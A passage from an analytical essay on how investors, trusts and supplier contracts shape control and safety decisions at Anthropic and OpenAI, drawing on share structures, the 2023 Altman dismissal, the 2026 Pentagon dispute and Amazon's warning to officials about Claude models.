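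| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three directors the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all seven buyers in the November 2026 private placement, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, received Class N shares.

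Voting rights would give Amazon and Google little influence at present. If their shares carried votes, the two would hold 28 percent of the 49.9 percent split among ordinary shareholders, or about 14 percent of the total, and the founders could still outvote everyone else combined. Public investors are no better off, since Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

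A deadlock among the founders would change this. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide. Venture firms that have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic presumably hold Class A and could then affect the outcome, but Amazon and Google could not.

The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at their company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Shareholders who wanted new directors would have to win elections in more than one year, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

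Before the listing, venture investors had their own seat on Anthropic's board, elected by holders of preferred stock and filled by Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Under an earlier charter, decisions listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors or the person in that seat. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter no longer contained this power by the fall of 2026, though a private agreement probably still gave the seat some powers. Since the listing, the founders' share has controlled all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. Razavi could stay on the board, but she would need the founders' support rather than the venture investors'.

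Employees' Class E shares carry a narrower vote, limited to specified protections, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who goes to work for a rival loses the shares. Amazon and Microsoft have no votes, but they keep their shares while building rival models and owning part of OpenAI.

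### The trust and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power over Anthropic than any outside investor. But Anthropic says in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, Popular AI reports. The trustees therefore can't hold back a model themselves, but they can give advice and choose directors who would hold one back. They also receive advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops.

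The board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust elected both. No investor had a representative on the committee.

Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four in office at the time: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. A fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. The trust may still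 do its job well, but its members are closer to the company than the word "independent" suggests.

Critics have long doubted that the trust could withstand a determined group of shareholders, because a large enough majority can overrule it. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described this power as a kind of failsafe for stockholders and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

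The main objection in the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was that outsiders couldn't tell how strong this failsafe was, because Anthropic hadn't published the size of the majority it required. If that majority was low enough, a few large shareholders might have been able to abolish the trust whenever they disliked the trustees' decisions. The trust's rules were still secret four days before Anthropic filed for its listing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German.

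In a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the same critic became less worried that large stockholders could get around the trustees through a clause that lets them enforce the trust agreement. loops found no provision for overriding the trust in the charter that applied just before the listing. Shareholders could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only if the trust agreed. Any power to overrule the trustees must therefore come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic published with its registration statement.

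The listing also changed who holds the votes. In June 2026 Fried could still describe the failsafe to Gioino as a check that investors had on the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google have no general votes. If the trust agreement counts votes as an ordinary shareholder election does, no majority is possible without the founders, because all the other shareholders together have only 49.9 percent of the votes.

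That addresses the fear that Amazon and Google could abolish the trust, but not the wider complaint that it is weak. If the founders decided to release a model that the trust's directors considered unsafe, and the employees backed the founders, the trust might not survive the dispute. Investors with stakes in rival labs would have little say in the outcome either way.

### Money that depends on milestones

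An investor without votes can still make demands before it pays. In a milestone tranche, it promises a sum but pays only when the lab meets a stated condition. Rijo reports that Google offered Anthropic $30 billion on such terms and can tie the money to revenue targets. By the time of the listing, $20 billion of conditional money remained. Google then bought $10 billion of shares, which counted toward the promise and left $10 billion outstanding. Zinner explains that Anthropic got the money for those shares without having to meet the remaining conditions.

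Amazon's agreement is similar, but its milestones depend on computing capacity. The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and it paid half of that early, at the listing.

A revenue target can discourage caution even if nobody intended it to. Suppose Anthropic is on course to qualify for Google's last $10 billion, and delaying a model by three months adds a 20 percent chance of missing the target. The delay then reduces Anthropic's expected funding by $2 billion, but if Anthropic missed the target, it would keep the shares it would have given Google in return. Anthropic can afford that risk because it has about $117 billion in new cash from the listing, but a lab that was short of money might not feel able to take it.

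An investor could set a safety milestone in the same way, paying only after outside evaluators had tested a lab's newest model. The conditions Rijo describes concern revenue and computing capacity, not safety practices. But Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including Google's revenue targets, Amazon's capacity units and several of the prices at which loans convert into shares, so the hidden passages could include a safety condition.

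It would be somewhat surprising if the redacted terms included a safety condition. US rules let a company redact contract terms only if it treats them as confidential and they are not material, which roughly means not important to investors. Anthropic seems to have redacted mainly numbers, since readers can still see that the targets exist and what they measure. A clause that let Google withhold billions of dollars over a failed safety test would be hard to call immaterial.

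Anthropic's suppliers do write penalties into contracts to protect themselves. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the rent on its chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period." On the full $42 billion, the extra four percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion a year. An investor that cared as much about testing as Broadcom does about its rent could have asked for a similar penalty.

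Amazon can exchange its convertible notes for shares only while its holding stays at or below 12 percent of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon could have waived this cap for the listing but chose not to. Amazon already holds 14.6 percent, so the cap is presumably measured against a larger share count, perhaps one that includes shares employees have yet to receive.

The cap has little effect on Amazon's financial incentive. The notes convert into a fixed number of shares (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026), so their value rises and falls with Anthropic's stock even while they remain loans. Amazon's exposure to Anthropic is therefore close to the 23.6 percent it would own after converting everything, and its hedge between Anthropic and OpenAI is even more lopsided than its shareholding suggests.

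The cap also doesn't cost Amazon any votes, because the new shares would be Class N. Amazon can lift the cap itself, so the cap probably protects Amazon rather than Anthropic's founders. Amazon may want to stay below a level at which regulators or accountants would treat it as having influence over the company, though that is a guess.

### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, cannot appoint any of its directors, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint all of them when the company restructured in October 2025. Gioino reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto decisions about safety. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, said the committee could even halt a model's release.

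OpenAI's safety committee therefore has, on paper, the power a cautious investor would want, but it is less certain that the committee would use it. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself, and nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. Directors who have approved a plan for the company may hesitate to block it when acting for the foundation.

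Investors might still weaken the committee without voting, just by offering too little for OpenAI's shares. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI struggled to list at a good price because of its structure and then asked the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The terms of the 2024 funding round already pushed OpenAI to restructure, which makes this more plausible.

Microsoft's rights come mostly from its commercial contract with OpenAI. In October 2025, the two companies announced terms that extended Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The license covered models OpenAI might build after reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies called for "appropriate safety guardrails" for those later models but did not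 specify them.

OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others.

Under the same terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed such a claim. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came sooner. Without the panel, OpenAI could have ended these rights by announcing AGI prematurely.

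The panel's job was to decide whether a system was AGI, not whether it was safe to release. It protected Microsoft from losing money too early, but gave neither Microsoft nor OpenAI a new way to delay a dangerous model. They have revised their contract several times, so some of the 2025 terms may no longer apply.

Microsoft has had one right that does concern safety, a place on the joint Deployment Safety Board that it and OpenAI set up to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. A strategic investor can therefore obtain a say over testing without voting rights. Microsoft had a good commercial reason to want this, since it sold OpenAI's models to its own customers and would share the blame for their failures. The October 2025 announcement didn't mention the board, so the board's later role is unclear.

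Amazon's further $35 billion for OpenAI is conditional too, but Amazon's announcement doesn't name the conditions. The rest of the announcement covers chips, cloud distribution and customized models, which suggests that the conditions are commercial or financial, and nothing in it suggests a safety test.

Microsoft's position at Mistral is weaker still. It made a convertible investment of only €15 million in 2024. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral the following year and received a seat on the company's strategic committee. ASML doesn't build rival models, but the difference in investment size is enough to explain why it got a seat and Microsoft didn't.

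### What US regulators found in the cloud partnerships

Regulators have seen more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which FTC staff published a year later, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

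The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity, some rights to share in the labs' revenue, and varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity rights. Consultation rights require a lab to discuss certain decisions with its partner. Control rights let the partner restrict some of the lab's choices, and exclusivity rights limit the lab's dealings with competitors. The labs also had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could obtain sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get.

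So an investor with no vote may have more influence than its shares alone would give it. A right to advance notice of decisions would help an investor with safety concerns, and access to technical information would make its questions harder to dismiss. But the staff was looking for harm to competition, and its main findings don't include a right to demand safety testing or delay a release. It worried that the partnerships might make it costly for labs to change suppliers and might limit other developers' access to chips and engineers.

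Some of the rights have since changed. Exclusivity in particular looks weaker now that OpenAI also buys from Amazon and all three of the largest clouds sell Claude.

### Whether a cloud company needs a vote

A cloud company might not need a vote to influence a lab if it can threaten the lab's business. Cloud marketplaces bring in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google more than $230 billion for computing capacity.

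Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put the computing needs of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested," ahead of its own, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Lichtenberg also quotes Lina Khan, who opened the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry as its chair. She told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

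A supplier would find the threat awkward to use. If Amazon refused to sell Claude until Anthropic delayed a risky model, many customers could buy Claude from Microsoft, Google or Anthropic itself, and some would also move other business away from Amazon. If the dispute reduced Anthropic's value by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on its Anthropic shares and notes. Anthropic would find it much harder to resist all three clouds acting together, but the law may not allow that.

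A threat to limit access to chips would be more serious, because a lab can't quickly move its largest training runs to another supplier. The supplier's contracts presumably oblige it to provide the capacity the lab has paid for, so it has the most leverage when the lab asks for more. That will happen often if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic needs more capacity than it has already ordered.

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon for the capacity it has committed to buy, whether or not it uses it, so neither supplier would lose those payments if Anthropic postponed a model for three months. A short delay would hardly change ΔB, the part of the investor's total gain or loss that comes from its other business. Amazon and Google therefore have less reason to oppose a brief delay than a supplier that earned money only when a lab used its machines.

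The same contracts make delays expensive for Anthropic. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is about $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Existing models would keep earning money during a delay, and Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. But a lab with bills this large has to keep growing, regardless of its suppliers' views on safety.

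The suppliers probably worry more about future sales. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a $200 billion failure by 2 percentage points was worth $536 million to Google through its Anthropic shares. If Google earns a 30 percent profit on its $121.3 billion contract (an invented margin), it makes about $36.4 billion, and it hopes to sign another contract of the same size. If pressing Anthropic on safety adds more than a 1.5 percent chance of losing that next contract, Google does better to keep quiet.

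If the failure would also cost Google the contract, oversight would be worth another $728 million, and Google could accept about a 3.5 percent chance of losing the sale. It could accept a higher chance if it expected to rent the same chips to another customer, since it would lose only the difference in profit. In that respect, selling to every lab makes a supplier more willing to risk losing a sale.

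Selling to every lab can also make a supplier more reluctant to pressure any of them. A cloud company that used one lab's dependence to influence that lab's releases would alarm the other AI companies that rent its chips. OpenAI, for example, might wonder whether its own contract with Amazon was safe. A supplier that wants business from the whole industry benefits from a reputation for not interfering, which could matter more to it than any single safety dispute.

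Zinner points out that the suppliers' contract rights don't prove that anyone has pressured Anthropic. Commercial dependence gives Amazon and Google more leverage than their shares do, especially when a lab needs more chips. But a supplier is most likely to use that leverage when a lab's behavior threatens the supplier's own customers or reputation, and least likely when the danger falls on the general public.

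### Why the rights are so weak

Most of the restrictions on investors' rights predate the investments in rival labs, so those investments can't have caused them. OpenAI put its mission ahead of its investors in 2019, when Microsoft was its main outside backer and had no stake in Anthropic. Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, more than two years before Amazon bought into OpenAI. Microsoft couldn't vote for OpenAI's directors even when OpenAI was the only lab it was closely tied to.

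That argument works less well for Google and Amazon, which were already developing their own models when they invested in Anthropic. A lab has an obvious reason not to give a competitor a board seat or a vote on its strategy. But rivalry doesn't seem to fully explain who gets Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. Micron and TSMC received them too, though they make memory and chips rather than frontier models, while venture firms that own parts of both labs can hold ordinary shares with votes. Anthropic seems to give non-voting shares to investors that are also business partners, whether or not they back rival labs.

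The limits on investors' voting power at Anthropic have more to do with the founders' wishes than with investors' stakes in rival labs. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholder pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked existing shareholders to approve the supervoting plan. Rijo reports that two charities that own shares have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote on their behalf. These measures apply equally to investors that own shares only in Anthropic and those that also own shares in OpenAI.

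Strategic investors probably accept shares without votes partly because they fear merger review. A company that buys shares in a competitor attracts less suspicion if it can't vote them. Lichtenberg compares the Anthropic stakes with Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which also carried no votes. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, although it said the seat was no longer necessary. Amazon may also have left its 12 percent cap in place to avoid looking more powerful.

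This explanation is hard to separate completely from hedging, since regulators worry about these investors partly because the investors compete with the labs. If Amazon had no models of its own and no OpenAI shares, it might have asked for a board seat at Anthropic, and the founders would have had less reason to refuse. Even then, Amazon would have had only one seat, and the founders and the trust would have chosen the other board members.

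## What investors did when safety and business conflicted

The Deployment Safety Board is the clearest known case of an investor with a formal say over a lab's safety testing. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI set up its procedures in 2021, before any law or public commitment required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, and several models, including GPT-4, went through one.

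Microsoft had almost no hedge at the time. It owned no part of Anthropic, and Nadella testified in 2026 that it had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI," according to the technology news site GeekWire. On the dilution view, such an investor should be among the most demanding.

Microsoft was sometimes less careful than OpenAI. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 through Bing on users in India without their knowledge, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that sometimes told users it wanted to be human. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about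 Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

Microsoft was a distributor as well as an owner, and distributors gain from early releases. The board gave Microsoft a way to slow OpenAI down, but in both conflicts OpenAI was the one urging caution.

### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board and received almost no warning. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

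The dismissal was not simply a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for a committee of OpenAI's new board and read more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, said all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us."

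Safety was still one of the things the directors wanted to trust Altman about. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that they doubted whether the board was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the unauthorized test in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Microsoft made that release, so an investor's action was one of the incidents that weakened the board's trust in Altman.

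Microsoft responded within a day. Its lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), which they could register on Monday morning. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, found that Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion. That would have covered their pay and the OpenAI shares they had yet to receive.

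The offer strengthened the employees' threat to resign. Employees who quit would normally lose their unvested shares, which for many were worth a great deal. With Microsoft ready to replace those shares, quitting would cost them little, and nearly all of the employees threatened to do it. The board then had to choose between taking Altman back and running a company with hardly any staff. Toner later testified that Microsoft had been a critical, if indirect, player in how OpenAI ended up, according to California Insider.

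Nadella also asked for changes to OpenAI's governance, saying in an interview reported while Altman was still out that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). On November 21, he and two other Microsoft executives exchanged messages with Altman about who should join a new board. GeekWire published the names they discussed. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and acknowledged in court that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. When one of Musk's lawyers asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem.

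Altman returned that night, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called the economist Larry Summers too risky a choice, but Summers became a director anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. But Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Microsoft had suggested, joined the board a few months later. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the court that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

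Microsoft had no vote but a lot of leverage in those four days, and used it to protect its supply of AI. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to "go to our competition." He testified that he also wanted to stop Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

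Microsoft might have been less determined to keep OpenAI's staff together if it had also held a large stake in Anthropic. *Amazon’s big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) cites a report by The Information that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic during the crisis. A large stake in Anthropic would therefore have offset part of what Microsoft stood to lose at OpenAI, giving it somewhat less reason to spend $25 billion, almost twice its whole commitment to OpenAI, on keeping the staff. This is the mechanism behind the dilution view, but here it would have weakened an investor's pressure on a board that was trying to oversee its chief executive.

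### Microsoft's other demands on OpenAI

The court documents also show that in quieter times Microsoft wanted OpenAI to bring in revenue. Murati testified that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, needed OpenAI to reach that goal to justify their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when ChatGPT should start charging for subscriptions, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best."

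Nadella didn't ask OpenAI to test its models less, but a lab that needs $100 million of sales to get $10 billion of investment has a strong reason to release products. The evidence is also one-sided, because Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits to support his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its mission and had no reason to include messages in which Microsoft urged caution. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

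Microsoft had another chance to make demands in 2025, because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring closing by the end of the year, so a refusal would have been very expensive for OpenAI. Much of the bargaining was about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion. The published terms contain little evidence that Microsoft also asked for stronger safety practices, beyond the unspecified guardrails for models built after AGI.

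Since the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft and OpenAI have come to depend less on each other. Microsoft has trained its own MAI models and invested in Anthropic. OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon six days after the restructuring closed. In 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and to let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider. The crisis may have encouraged Microsoft to diversify, but OpenAI also wanted more computing power than Microsoft was supplying. If OpenAI's board dismissed another chief executive today, Microsoft would have less to lose and probably less power over the result.

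### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In their 2023 article, Colvin and Robison asked what would happen if the business needs of Amazon or Google diverged from Anthropic's practices. An example came in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

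The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, so losing it hardly mattered. The designation was more dangerous because Hegseth said it would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business, although Anthropic disputed his authority to require this. Business customers supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at $19 billion a year. If a tenth of their spending had gone elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract.

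Anthropic's investors told its executives that they supported the company but wanted it to reach a settlement, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, which drew on seven people with knowledge of the talks. The venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted Anthropic and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

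None of this was a demand that Anthropic give up its limits. Some investors thought Amodei couldn't be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and the many customers who had come to Anthropic for his stance. Claude had just become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store. The investors mainly wanted to avoid the designation, and at least some of them saw that as compatible with keeping the limits.

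Smaller investors disagreed publicly about Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) interviewed six Anthropic investors for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap didn't agree with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company overall, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Anthropic had about 270 other shareholders, so these views may not be typical.

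The largest investors said less. Hegseth and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed Anthropic at a meeting around this time, and Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people interviewed for *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). But public silence is weak evidence of indifference. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. Jassy also talked with Amodei about the dispute.

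The timing invites suspicion about Amazon's motives. Its $50 billion investment in OpenAI became public at the end of the same week as Trump's order (ANI, *Amazon will invest $50 billion in OpenAI as they announce strategic partnership*, 2026). OpenAI had also just agreed, hours after the order, to supply the Pentagon in Anthropic's place.

Amazon's interest as a shareholder still lay with Anthropic, where its stake was far larger. Jassy was more likely cautious because Amazon sells cloud services to the government and didn't want to become the administration's next target.

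Microsoft's conduct is even harder to explain by its shareholdings. It owned far more of OpenAI than of Anthropic, so it stood to profit as a shareholder if the designation drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. Yet on March 10 it filed a brief asking the court to suspend the designation while Anthropic's lawsuit proceeded. The National (2026) quotes the filing, in which Microsoft describes itself as "an Anthropic partner" and asks the court to protect existing contracts and its "ongoing use of Anthropic products." Microsoft used Claude in its own products, so the designation threatened its business directly.

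| Investor in Anthropic | Interest in a rival lab in March 2026 | Known response to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Had just agreed to buy into OpenAI; builds the Nova models | Spoke with Amodei; reportedly declined to defend Anthropic to Hegseth |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI; builds the MAI models | Filed a court brief supporting Anthropic |
| Nvidia | About 4% of OpenAI | Belongs to a trade group that wrote to the Pentagon |
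| ICONIQ | Also invests in OpenAI | Urged a solution and consulted other investors |

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, sent a letter on March 4 expressing concern about using a supply-chain designation in "a procurement dispute," but did not name Anthropic. OpenAI went further. Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy there, said the company was trying to get the designation removed. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed their own brief for Anthropic, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

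Rival labs had their own reason to help, because if the government could blacklist one lab for limiting the use of its models, it could do the same to them. Under the common-owner view, this kind of spillover should unite investors, but here it united competitors, who had reason to cooperate even without shared owners.

All four investors in the table were hedged, so it has no unhedged investor to compare them with. The best candidate for comparison is Menlo Ventures, which in February 2026 had backed Anthropic and not OpenAI, but the accounts by Reuters, Albergotti and Mathews don't mention it. Those accounts also don't identify which of the frustrated investors owned OpenAI shares.

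Anthropic kept its limits and sued. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*), and a narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

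The episode gives the insulation view some support. The investors asked for steps toward compromise, and Anthropic's leaders could refuse without fearing for their jobs. But nobody knows whether investors with real voting power would have forced the company to drop the limits, and the surge in new customers would have given those investors a commercial reason to keep them.

### Amazon's warning about Claude

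Three months later, Amazon did raise a safety concern about Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon's researchers had used Claude Fable 5 to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks, according to *Amazon CEO reportedly raised Anthropic model concerns before government crackdown* (2026). On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide.

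This is the closest known case of a hedged investor pressing for more safety at a frontier lab. Customers everywhere lost access to the models, a far more drastic result than a shareholder could normally obtain, though Amazon may not have intended it. Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns with officials that week, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), so his warning may not have been decisive. An Amazon spokesperson told the Journal that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

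Amazon's motives are uncertain. It owned a large part of Anthropic and earned money by reselling Claude, so it stood to lose from a ban, which makes a sincere concern about security more plausible. But Amazon also builds competing models, and customers who couldn't use Fable 5 might have turned to its own Nova or to an OpenAI model on its cloud.

Those alternatives may have reduced the amount Amazon stood to lose by giving the warning. Suppose Amazon earns $100 million from customers who use a Claude model, and 60 percent of them would switch to another model on its cloud if that one disappeared. Amazon would then lose about $40 million instead of $100 million, assuming it earns as much on the other models. An investor that depended entirely on Claude would have more reason to keep quiet. On this reasoning, hedging can make an investor more willing to report a danger, but it also makes a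 false or exaggerated report more tempting.

Amazon used its technical expertise and its access to officials, neither of which came from its shares. The available accounts don't show whether it had first taken the problem to Anthropic. If it had, and Anthropic had refused to act, that would be good evidence that even a very large owner had little influence inside the company. If it hadn't, Amazon may have thought the government could act faster, or may have wanted something other than a fix.

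### An investor who put safety first

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in AI companies because he thought AI threatened humanity. He was an early backer and director of DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. If a lab was going to raise the money anyway, he wanted it to come from someone who would support caution.

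From the start, Tallinn was glad that a lab focused on safety would exist, but he worried that another competitor would speed up the race. Instead of joining Anthropic's board himself, he argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his concerns. Muehlhauser became a director.

By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. That spring the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained of "a dissonance" between labs' private worries and their public reluctance to do anything about them. He had come to think governments should limit the computing power used to train new models.

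He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said it could have released Claude much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. But he didn't claim credit for the delay. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, so they may well have waited without prompting from an investor.

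Hedging can't explain Tallinn's disappointment. DeepMind's shareholders sold the company to Google in 2014, seven years before he invested in Anthropic, so he wasn't weighing one lab's value against the other's. He also had an unusually strong incentive to ask for safety, because he cared about it for its own sake. But he had no way to make a lab do something its leaders didn't want to do. His influence was probably greatest in 2021, when Anthropic had few other backers. The entire $124 million round that year was less than a thousandth of what Anthropic had raised by the time it went public.

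### How much these cases reveal about hedging

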